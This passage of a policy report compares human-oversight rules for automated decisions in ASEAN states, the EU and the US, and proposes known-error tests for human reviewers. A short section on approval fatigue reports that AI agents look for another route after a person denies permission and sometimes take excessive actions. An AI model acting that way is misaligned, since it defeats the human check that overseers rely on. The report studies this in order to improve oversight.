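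In Indonesia, she can object under Article 10, and the new regulation will be in force by then. The retailer must give her information about the technology and, if it accepts her objection, offer an alternative such as having a recruiter assess her. If somebody had clicked "confirm", she would first have to argue that the click did not count. She can also request access to her data, which the retailer must grant within 72 hours. If the software had wrongly recorded a five-year break, she could have that corrected. But the two years are accurate. The fault is in what the software infers from them, so she needs a person who can disagree with that inference.

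In Malaysia, the retailer should have told the applicant about the automated decision in its privacy notice. She can withdraw her consent in writing, and the retailer must then stop processing her data. This stops the automated decision but probably also ends her application, because a recruiter can't assess her without using that data. She can ask for human review and cite the regulator's advice against relying on AI alone, but the retailer can refuse without breaching any express right of hers.

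Access to a human reviewer may also depend on whether the software uses AI. The law firm HHQ reads the Malaysian guideline as covering only decisions that use AI, so it would not cover a fixed rule that rejects every applicant with a career break of more than a year. The other law firms do not describe such a limit. The limit would make little sense to a rejected applicant, because she would lose the same job either way.

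### A review procedure for the strictest rules

A retailer that wants one procedure for every country should combine the Philippine standard for reviewers with the Indonesian duty to offer an alternative to the automated decision. It should settle the details before launch, as part of the data protection impact assessment that Indonesia's regulation will require and Malaysia's guideline recommends for automated decision systems.

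The procedure starts with the rejection message. The retailer should tell each applicant that it used software to help make the decision, name the main factors, and include a link for requesting a review and adding information. A general sentence in a privacy policy isn't enough, since few people will look for it after a rejection.

The reviewer should be a recruiter who knows the job, understands the software's common errors and did not handle the original rejection. Mondaq's *Profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* describes the European standard as review by someone who has the authority to change the decision and examines all relevant data, along with anything the person adds. The retailer should therefore give the reviewer written authority to put the applicant back on the shortlist without permission from the software's supplier or the manager who wants the vacancy filled.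 The reviewer should read the full application and the applicant's comments before looking at the score. The reviewer then needs to see the cut-off, the data as the software read it and the factors that lowered the score.

The Philippine advisory sets no deadline for this review, and the 72-hour deadlines that PPC Land lists for Indonesia do not cover objections. The retailer could acknowledge a request and send the applicant her data within 72 hours, then decide within ten working days. It must also keep a place on the shortlist open until then, because a favourable decision will do little for her once someone else has the job. If the retailer has to fill the job sooner, it must also finish the review sooner.

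After the review, the applicant should receive a new decision with reasons specific to her case. For example, the retailer could tell her that the reviewer disregarded her two-year career break and has invited her to an interview, or that she still lacks a licence the job requires. A reply such as "We have reviewed your application and confirm the result" doesn't show that anyone read her application. The retailer should then check whether the same fault affected other people. If career breaks lowered her score, they also lowered the scores of applicants who never asked for a review, and the retailer should reopen those files.

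At 20 minutes per review, requests from 5 per cent of the 2,400 rejected applicants would take 40 hours a month. If clearer messages raised the share to 15 per cent, the 360 reviews would take 120 hours. In the same time, a recruiter could spend three minutes checking every rejection before sending it. If more than 15 per cent of applicants asked for a review, checking every rejection first would take less time, and it would also help those who would not have asked.

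## Meeting EU and US rules with the same system

The retailer's review procedure would be useful outside Southeast Asia too, because European law and some American state laws also call for a competent reviewer who can change the result. The legal effect of the review differs by jurisdiction. A bank's credit software can come off Vietnam's high-risk list once an officer approves the loans, but in the EU the officer's approval generally does not change the software's legal classification. California falls between the two because its rules depend on how good the review is.

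### What the EU's AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to providers that put systems on the EU market, even if they are established outside the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Singapore company that sold triage software to a hospital in Hanoi would therefore be a provider under EU law if it also sold the software in Lyon.

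Article 14 governs the design of high-risk systems. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* obliges the provider to supply the system in a form that enables its overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
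- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure so that it halts safely.

If a bank in Frankfurt uses software to score loan applicants, a credit officer must be able to grant a loan despite a low score, and someone must be able to take the software out of service. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every score before it takes effect, so a human-over-the-loop system can comply. The article also requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives a provider some room to defend a weak control.

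The requirement on automation bias is the least demanding of the five, since an officer can be aware of the bias and still accept a wrong score. A provider could do more by hiding the score until the officer has read the application. Article 14 does not expressly require this, but its general rule that measures must match the risk could support it.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker misses 10 per cent of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1 per cent. But two people looking at the same photographs may well be fooled by the same resemblance, so the share they both miss is probably between 1 and 10 per cent. Police,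 border, migration and asylum authorities need not follow the rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though their mistakes can deprive someone of their liberty.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This resembles the Philippine standard for reviewers and goes further than Thailand's draft, whose standard is "capable" personnel. "Support" presumably includes enough time, but the article sets no minimum.

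The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Someone on the deployer's staff therefore needs the power to stop the system. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by complying with EU rules on the internal governance of financial institutions, but it still has to appoint competent overseers.

A person who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for an explanation. *Article 86* of the EU AI Act covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right still applies when a loan officer signs off on the decision, but it does not entitle the applicant to a new one.

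### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The right to a human reviewer comes from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

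On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from another company and having an employee make the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how the agency had calculated it, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms. It argued that it had merely supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

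The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case said an insufficient score almost always led to refusal. In its ruling, the court was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

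The ruling matters to Southeast Asian companies that sell scores to European lenders. A company in Singapore may be making automated decisions under the GDPR even if it never refuses anyone a loan itself. It should find out how often its customers depart from the score, and require them to report any change in that practice. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A lender that departs from the score in one case out of 200 would have difficulty arguing that it does not rely on it strongly, while one that departs in 60 has a much better argument.

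In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. AlgoSoc reads Article 86 of the AI Act as relevant only where the GDPR gives no such right. Article 86 would then mainly be useful when a person took a real part in the decision, so that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply.

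The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 to make automated decisions easier, which AK Europa opposes. A first compromise draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A company designing its system now should assume that the ban will remain.

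### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment and employment. Those two uses had been due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

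One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

Under the amended Article 111, the EU AI Act applies to a high-risk system put into service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that launches credit software in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged may therefore avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely, while a competitor that launches the same software in January 2028 must meet them immediately. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Vietnam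 is stricter, since a listed credit system already in use must comply by September 2027 even if the bank changes nothing.

Article 86's status is less clear. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it is not in the chapter that the EU postponed. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so if a rejected applicant requested an explanation now, the bank could reply that its software is not yet legally high-risk. The GDPR is the safer basis for her request because its rights already apply.

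### Federal and state rules in the US

The US has no general statute on human oversight of AI. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. As in the EU, involving a person in the decision does not by itself take a system out of that category.

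An agency must test a high-impact AI system and assess its impact before use, monitor it, train its operators and maintain suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices. An agency that cannot meet them must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum does not bind private companies directly, but agencies will probably put similar demands in their contracts with Southeast Asian suppliers.

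California has the most precise rules on what counts as human involvement. Its privacy agency completed regulations on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses that already use such software for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. These decisions include lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules apply when software replaces a human decision or substantially replaces it, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must:

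- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

A recruiter who only clicks "confirm" on each rejection fails the second condition, so the California rules would still apply to the retailer. The retailer would have to notify applicants before using the software, explain the software's logic on request and generally let them opt out. A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

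Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required deployers to offer an appeal against adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed the act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision-making, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and explaining adverse ones, and it lets people request human review where commercially reasonable. A company that designed its system around the 2024 text should recheck each duty.

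Other state laws cover developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires a person to approve individual decisions, and a bank that only uses such a model to sort applications has no duty under either law to provide a reviewer.

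The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and asked for a proposal for a federal law that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies should keep preparing for the January deadlines unless Congress passes such a law or a court blocks the state rules.

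### The rules side by side

The table omits sector law, which can add duties in each of these places. The Singapore row covers its voluntary AI frameworks.

| Rules | Trigger | Reviewer's powers | Reviewer's competence | Accountable party | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Guide | Severity and probability of harm | Depend on the chosen degree of involvement | Understands what drives the output and takes time to assess it | Deployer, for decisions made by the system | None |
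| Singapore | Risk of the use; for agents, high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions | Approve, reject or edit an agent's proposed action | Training, with checks on whether approval works | The organisation that deploys the system | None under the frameworks |
| Vietnam | Use on the high-risk list, often only if no person approves | Oversee and intervene | Some entries name a job, such as credit officer | Provider for classification and design; deployer for use | Suspension or recall, among others |
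| EU AI Act | Intended purpose | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | Competence, training, authority and support | Provider for design; deployer for overseers | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for most breaches |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Reconsider and change the decision | Must be able to intervene meaningfully | The organisation that makes the decision, which can include a scoring agency | Fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover |
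| US federal agencies | Output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Oversee and intervene; review on appeal | Training suited to the system | The agency | The agency stops using the system |
| California | Significant decision without real human involvement | Make or change the decision | Can interpret the output and analyses other information | The business that uses the software | Fines of up to about $8,000 per violation |
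| Colorado, from 2027 | Automated technology that materially influences an important decision | Reconsider an adverse decision | The review must be meaningful | Mainly the deployer | Action by the attorney general |
| State frontier laws | Size of the model and its developer | None for individual decisions | None | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) argues for a binding regional agreement because most of ASEAN's documents cannot impose sanctions. But sanctions alone would not define a reviewer's duties. Vietnam's law includes sanctions but does not define independent approval.

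What triggers each law matters most to a company that operates in several of these places. The EU's rules depend on what the provider intends the system to do, California's on what the reviewer actually does, and Vietnam's often on both. Changing the work of the bank's officers can therefore change the company's duties in Vietnam and California without changing the system's classification under the AI Act.

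### One loan in Hanoi, Frankfurt and Los Angeles

Suppose a dressmaker who trades under her own name applies for a loan to buy sewing machines. The bank's software uses her household income, past repayments and business accounts, and scores her below the cut-off. The bank put the software into service in January 2028, after the new duties had taken effect. In Vietnam, the loan is above the central bank's threshold.

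The bank has much the same three options as the Vietnamese bank described earlier.

| Rules | Software decides alone | Officer signs after one minute | Officer reviews for 20 minutes and decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's AI law | High-risk | Apparently not high-risk, if the signature counts as independent approval | Not high-risk under the credit entry |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
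| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | Probably applies | Probably does not apply, unless the officer nearly always follows the score |
| California's rules | Apply | Apply | Do not apply |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it cannot change the system's purpose. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but having that oversight does not exempt a system from the high-risk classification. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm William Fry, and could still change it, though the position on human involvement follows closely from how the Act defines a high-risk system.

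Under a narrow exception, a provider can exempt a listed system if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a human assessment or improves work that a person has already completed. The person's role may help to show that the task is that limited. Software that checks whether payslips are legible might qualify. The system that scores the dressmaker would not, because the exception excludes systems that profile people, and predicting her reliability from her income and repayments is profiling.

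Splitting the software into parts would not help either. If one component collects her records, a second calculates the score and a third drafts the refusal, the Commission would treat them as one system, provided they materially influence the decision together. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that work together. A procedural part could still be exempt if it is genuinely separate and does not feed into the examination of her case.

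Unlike the officer's signature, the choice of data can affect whether the software is high-risk. According to the Commission, sole traders count as natural persons, but a system that uses only business data does not evaluate a natural person. If the bank removed the dressmaker's household income and personal repayments and scored only her business accounts, the software would apparently not be high-risk under the credit entry. This is a strange result for her, since she would still be refused the loan and personally liable for her debts. This interpretation also gives the bank a reason to ignore information that might have counted in her favour.

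California's automated decision rules can cover the dressmaker's business loan but would probably not cover an ordinary car loan, because state privacy law excludes personal information already covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That act protects customers who obtain financial services for household purposes. A separate federal law on equal credit opportunity requires the bank to notify her of a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving her completed application, and either give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It does not entitle her to have a person decide again.

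The bank can use one design in Vietnam, the EU and California. It should give officers the EU's powers to override and stop the software, train them to meet California's three conditions, and record what they examined so it can defend the independence of their approval in Vietnam. The 20-minute review, which takes about 333 hours a month for 1,000 applications, removes the software from Vietnam's high-risk list and from California's rules. The software remains high-risk in the EU, but the review makes it much easier to argue that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply.

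The bank could instead automate the decision and offer an appeal. If the software refuses 400 people a month and 5 per cent of them ask for a 30-minute review, the reviews take ten hours. Vietnam allows this arrangement after a conformity assessment, and California accepts the appeal in place of an opt-out. The EU allows it if the bank meets its duties under the AI Act and one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, such as the applicant's explicit consent. The bank saves 323 hours, but it has to produce a good deal of documentation, and no one reads the applications of the 380 people who do not appeal.

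### Does the region copy Brussels?

Many lawyers see Vietnam's AI law as an imitation of the EU's because of the vocabulary the two share. Le and Do, in *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, call it "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", a term for the way EU rules spread to companies and governments elsewhere. They point to its classification by risk and to concepts similar to those in the AI Act.

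Han-Wei Liu, however, compared Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore and found that none reproduces the EU's framework, according to the abstract published by Solum. Each recombines shared concepts to suit its own legal traditions, institutions and development priorities. Liu calls this selective adaptation and contrasts it with the transplantation that strong accounts of the Brussels effect predict.

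Among the oversight rules, Thailand's draft gives Le and Do's view the most support. It would require deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign capable people to oversight and keep logs for at least six months. All three duties appear in Article 26 of the AI Act, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Vietnam likewise divides the work between a provider who designs for human oversight and a deployer who maintains it.

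Liu's argument is stronger on what those duties cover and when they apply. Vietnam adopted the EU's category of high-risk systems but often lets human approval remove a system from it, which the European Commission expressly rejects. Vietnam also bans faking human oversight, which the AI Act does not prohibit in those terms. Baker McKenzie notes that the Vietnamese law has many terms similar to the EU's but also many differences, including a list of prohibited acts instead of a category of unacceptable risk. Thailand's draft adds strict liability for damage, which the AI Act does not include.

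The ASEAN Guide is a poor example of copying the EU, because the Singapore framework behind it dates from 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Liu finds that the regional guides largely agree with principles from the OECD, UNESCO, the UN General Assembly and APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. When an idea appears in all of these, resemblance to the EU text alone does not show where a government found it.

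The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by influence. Le and Do's argument requires only that Vietnam borrowed the EU's concepts, which it did. Liu disputes the claim that the region adopts the EU's rules more or less whole, and the evidence on oversight supports him. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has described three possible futures for the region: common ASEAN norms, a split between countries that follow the EU, the US or China, and a hybrid. The current oversight rules look most like the hybrid.

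Liu compares legal texts, so his finding does not measure the EU's influence through products. A supplier that builds an override and a stop function for EU customers may also include them in systems it sells in Vietnam, because maintaining two versions costs money. Southeast Asian deployers could then receive these controls without any change in their own law, but they would still have to appoint someone with the authority and time to use them.

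## Testing whether the human reviewer has real control

A competent bank officer with an override button and 20 minutes per file can correct the bank's software, but may still not do so when it is wrong. The ASEAN Guide, Vietnam's statute and the EU's AI Act all rest on the assumption that a person who can overrule a machine will do so in the right cases. Researchers have tested this assumption on recruiters and bankers, and have begun to study it in people who supervise AI agents.

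### The European Commission's experiment

In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results.

The team first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The team used the results to train a biased AI, which took gender and nationality into account, and a fair AI, which ignored both. Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Recruiters tried to pick whoever would do more sums, bankers whoever would repay more, and better choices earned them more money. About a third worked alone, a third received the biased AI's grades and a third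 the fair AI's. The team told those who received grades which kind of AI they had.

The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the biased AI as often as the fair one.

| | Recruiters: sums done by the chosen applicant | Bankers: amount repaid on a loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | 59.1 | 109.1 |
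| Professional with the biased AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Professional with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Always following the biased AI | 64.8 | 119.8 |
| Always following the fair AI | 61.2 | 114.9 |

These reviewers constantly overrode the software without benefit. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, calls this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and contrasts it with automation bias.

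The biased advice, which favoured men and Germans, still made the professionals less likely to pick Italians. Its effect on women is less clear. Professionals working alone had favoured women, and the conference paper reports that the biased AI turned this into discrimination against them. In the full report's detailed analysis, the bias against men shrank overall and reversed among male professionals. The fair AI removed the gender bias, but German professionals who used it still favoured Germans over Italians.

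The experiment is limited because five minutes of sums is a poor stand-in for a job, the professionals earned only a few euros, and they never learned how their choices turned out. The team also did not test the AI on a separate group of applicants, so the table may overstate the benefit of following it. The finding that people failed to tell good advice from bad is more certain than the estimated size of the loss.

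Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it, so auditing reviewers by questionnaire may not identify those who defer to it.

### When people follow bad advice

In a University of Washington hiring experiment, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. One remedy reduced the bias by 13 per cent.

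The set-up may explain part of the difference from the JRC's results. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason to prefer one of them over another and the AI could easily sway their choice. Real shortlists often contain such near-ties, and a reviewer who corrects an obvious mistake may still follow the software whenever candidates are nearly equal.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The same article cites child welfare experts who did correct erroneous advice. Human review can evidently work, but its success in one office does not show that it works in another.

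### Approval fatigue with AI agents

Agents make the reviewer's task harder because they request approval so often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, these figures cannot show how often approval prompts prevent harm.

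In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust. Refusing one command may not stop what the agent was trying to do, because agents look for another route after a person denies permission.

Part of the problem is that reviewers may see too little to judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer very little information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the reviewer may need facts that the action itself doesn't show. A S$4,000 payment by the distributor's agent looks ordinary until the reviewer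 learns that it is the fifth to the same supplier that week.

The usual alternative to human approval is to have a second AI approve actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer no other alternative, and that users may have little or no control over the automated reviewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated reviewers missed some excessive actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. That paper compares human approval, user-written rules and automated review by how many excessive actions each blocks, how many prompts it produces and how much of people's time it takes. A deployer could use the same measures to choose between them.

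### Singapore's eye screening

A cost model, not an experiment on reviewers, has compared human, automated and mixed review in Singapore's national eye screening for people with diabetes. Clinics photograph patients' retinas and send the images to a reading centre. In the original procedure, a trained technician graded every image and a more skilled one confirmed suspected disease. An AI system called SELENA+ can replace the first technician or both.

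*Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used data on 39,006 patients from 2015 and found that mixed human and AI review was the cheapest option. *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs* (Ta, Goh and colleagues, 2022) explains that full automation saves the technicians' wages but sends more healthy people to an eye specialist.

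The table takes 1,000 patients, assumes that 100 of them need a referral, and applies the model's accuracy figures as listed in the review *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*.

| Review | Cost per patient (US$) | Patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Automated | 66 | 10 | 164 |
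| Mixed | 62 | 10 | 4 |

The human check removes 160 false alarms but finds none of the ten patients the AI missed, because the technician sees only the images the AI has flagged. Doctors who check only the patients flagged by the chest-pain software can't find the patients it missed either. The model uses the same rate of missed disease for all three methods, so it assumes that the technician never dismisses a real case.

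Mixed review has taken longer to put into practice than the early accounts suggest. Ta and colleagues date its full deployment to January 2022, but *Specialists explain how to maximize impact of AI-enabled diabetes-related retinopathy screening* (ADA Meeting News), which covers a 2025 conference, reports that people were still grading all the images. *RIE项目之一：人工智能眼疾分析系统引入23家综合诊所* (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026) reports that people still reviewed the reports in August 2026, but the authorities planned to let the system release those that need no referral. They expect this to halve the workload.

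Under the mixed model, 77 per cent of cases would never reach a human grader, according to ADA Meeting News. The programme screens 120,000 to 200,000 people a year, so checking a random 1 per cent of the cleared cases would add only about 900 to 1,500 reviews a year. Those reviews would provide an estimate of how many patients the AI wrongly clears.

The evidence from Southeast Asia on how reviewers behave is weak. The screening study models costs, and the Khazanah Research Institute's figures on judges in Borneo show how often they followed the software, not whether they were right to. A bank in Manila has to test its own officers because it cannot assume that they behave like recruiters in Milan.

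### Does an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He contends that the vast majority of the evidence shows people cannot provide the protection policymakers expect. Governments that believe in this safeguard, he argues, adopt algorithms with a false sense of security. The vendors and policymakers behind the algorithms then face less accountability for the harm, and the reviewer who signed the decision becomes the easiest person to blame.

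Under Vietnam's credit entry, an officer's approval takes loan software off the high-risk list, so the bank doesn't need a conformity assessment. If the officer catches few errors, the approval does little to replace that assessment.

The usual reply is that Green's evidence concerns badly supported reviewers, and that reviewers with training, real authority and regular audits would do much better. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, calls human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) draws on the JRC experiment to recommend training, guidelines on when to override, and continuous monitoring.

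The data support only part of that reply. In the JRC experiment, 44 per cent of the professionals had more than five years' experience and 55 per cent often used decision support software, so experience and the power to override are not enough. But the professionals had no practice with this AI and received no feedback, and those interviewed afterwards asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The experiment did not test the recommended remedies, so it cannot show whether they work.

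Singapore's eye technicians are a better example of trained and audited reviewers. In regular audits before AI was introduced, they correctly identified about 90 per cent of patients with the disease and 90 per cent of those without it, judged against eye specialists. This shows that audited staff can do a narrow task well, but not whether they would reject a wrong answer from the AI.

Green's argument is therefore strongest against rules that treat a reviewer's presence as protection without requiring evidence that the review works, and weaker against review that an organisation has tested. Walter (2023) sensibly proposes using human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harmful outcomes in the case at hand.

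### A test with known errors

An organisation needs to know the right answer to tell whether a reviewer missed an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to judging whether automation bias has affected a decision. In daily work, nobody knows which outputs are wrong, but an organisation can test reviewers by inserting cases whose right answers it already knows.

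1. Collect past errors that came to light through complaints, appeals or later checks, and remove personal details. Include wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals, and some errors that are hard to spot.
2. Have two experienced people agree on the right answer to each case without seeing the AI's output.
3. Mix the cases into the ordinary queue at different times of day. Tell reviewers that tests take place, but not which cases they are.
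4. Block the test cases from taking effect. For an AI agent, this means running the action in a sandbox, so that an approved false payment moves no money.
5. Record the share of errors caught, the override rate and the time spent on each case. Have a senior colleague check a sample of ordinary overrides to see how many were mistaken.

Suppose a bank's reviewer handles 200 loan decisions a day and the software gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which is four errors a day, or 80 in a month of 20 working days. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the reviewer has 144 seconds per case. If reading a file properly takes six minutes, the bank needs two and a half reviewers for this work. It can calculate this before running any test.

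The bank adds three test cases a day, or 60 a month. One day's results would prove little, because a reviewer who misses half of all errors has a one in eight chance of catching all three. If the reviewer catches 45 of the 60, the estimated catch rate is 75 per cent, with a margin of error from about 63 to 84 per cent. At that rate, the reviewer would miss 20 of the month's 80 real errors.

The bank should set the failure level before it sees the results, and base it on the harm. If it decides that no more than 20 wrong decisions a month may reach customers, it needs a catch rate of 75 per cent. It could then use these limits:

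- 45 or more of the 60 caught: the review passes.
- 39 to 44 caught: the bank repeats the test for another month.
- 38 or fewer caught: the review has failed.

A reviewer whose true catch rate is 75 per cent would fail the test only about 3 per cent of the time, while one who catches half would fail it more than 98 per cent of the time. A 75 per cent catch rate would be far too low for a decision that could kill someone.

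The timing of missed errors can point to their cause. Suppose a bank's reviewer catches 18 of 20 errors in the morning, 16 of 20 around midday and 11 of 20 in the last hours. The total is 45 out of 60, but because the reviewer catches fewer errors as the day goes on, the bank should shorten the queue before it blames the reviewer's ability.

The test probably overstates slightly how well reviewers catch errors. They may look harder when they expect a test or when errors are more common, and the test raises the share of wrong outputs from 2 to about 3.4 per cent. The results are also only as reliable as the agreed answers. Whether an applicant's income was misread is a matter of fact, but people can disagree about whether a rejection was fair. To test for discrimination, the bank can insert pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality and compare the decisions across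 many pairs.

### Why the override rate is not enough

ASEAN warns about reviewers who click "approve" out of habit, and Singapore advises deployers to audit approvals, so a bank may be tempted to track the override rate alone. In the example, that rate combines two different things:

override rate = 2% × share of errors caught + 98% × share of correct outputs wrongly changed

One number cannot reveal both shares. The table shows what different reviewers might do with the same 4,000 cases in a month.

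| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Override rate | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 80 |
| Changes only obvious errors | 20 | 0 | 0.5% | 60 |
| Reads carefully | 60 | 20 | 2% | 40 |
| Overrides at random | 2 | 78 | 2% | 156 |

The last two reviewers have the same override rate, but one halves the number of wrong decisions and the other nearly doubles it. Similarly, 20 overrides in 4,000 cases could come from the reviewer who misses 60 of the software's 80 errors, or from one who catches all 20 errors made by better software.

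Correct outputs are so much more common than errors that a reviewer who catches 75 per cent of the errors still makes the overall result worse if they also change more than about 1.5 per cent of the correct outputs. The bank should therefore treat the review as failed if mistaken overrides outnumber the errors caught, whatever the score on the test cases. Where a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval, the bank should give wrongful refusals more weight in this comparison.

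If the review fails the test, the bank can give reviewers fewer cases, show them better information or train them on the errors they missed, and then test again with new cases. Until the review passes, the signature on each file is not protecting the customer, so the bank should assess the system's risk as if it were human-out-of-the-loop.

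## Answering to the regulator when oversight fails

If a bank finds that its reviewers miss half of the software's errors, it can fix its review process before anyone outside learns of the problem. Once those errors harm a customer, or an inspector asks for the logs, the bank no longer controls the outcome. An authority may stop the system, a court may order compensation, and the published findings may do the bank more damage than either.

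### Inspection in Vietnam

Vietnam's authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically, though the statute does not specify how often. For medium-risk systems they rely on reports, random samples or assessments by independent organisations. They normally look at low-risk systems only after an incident or a complaint.

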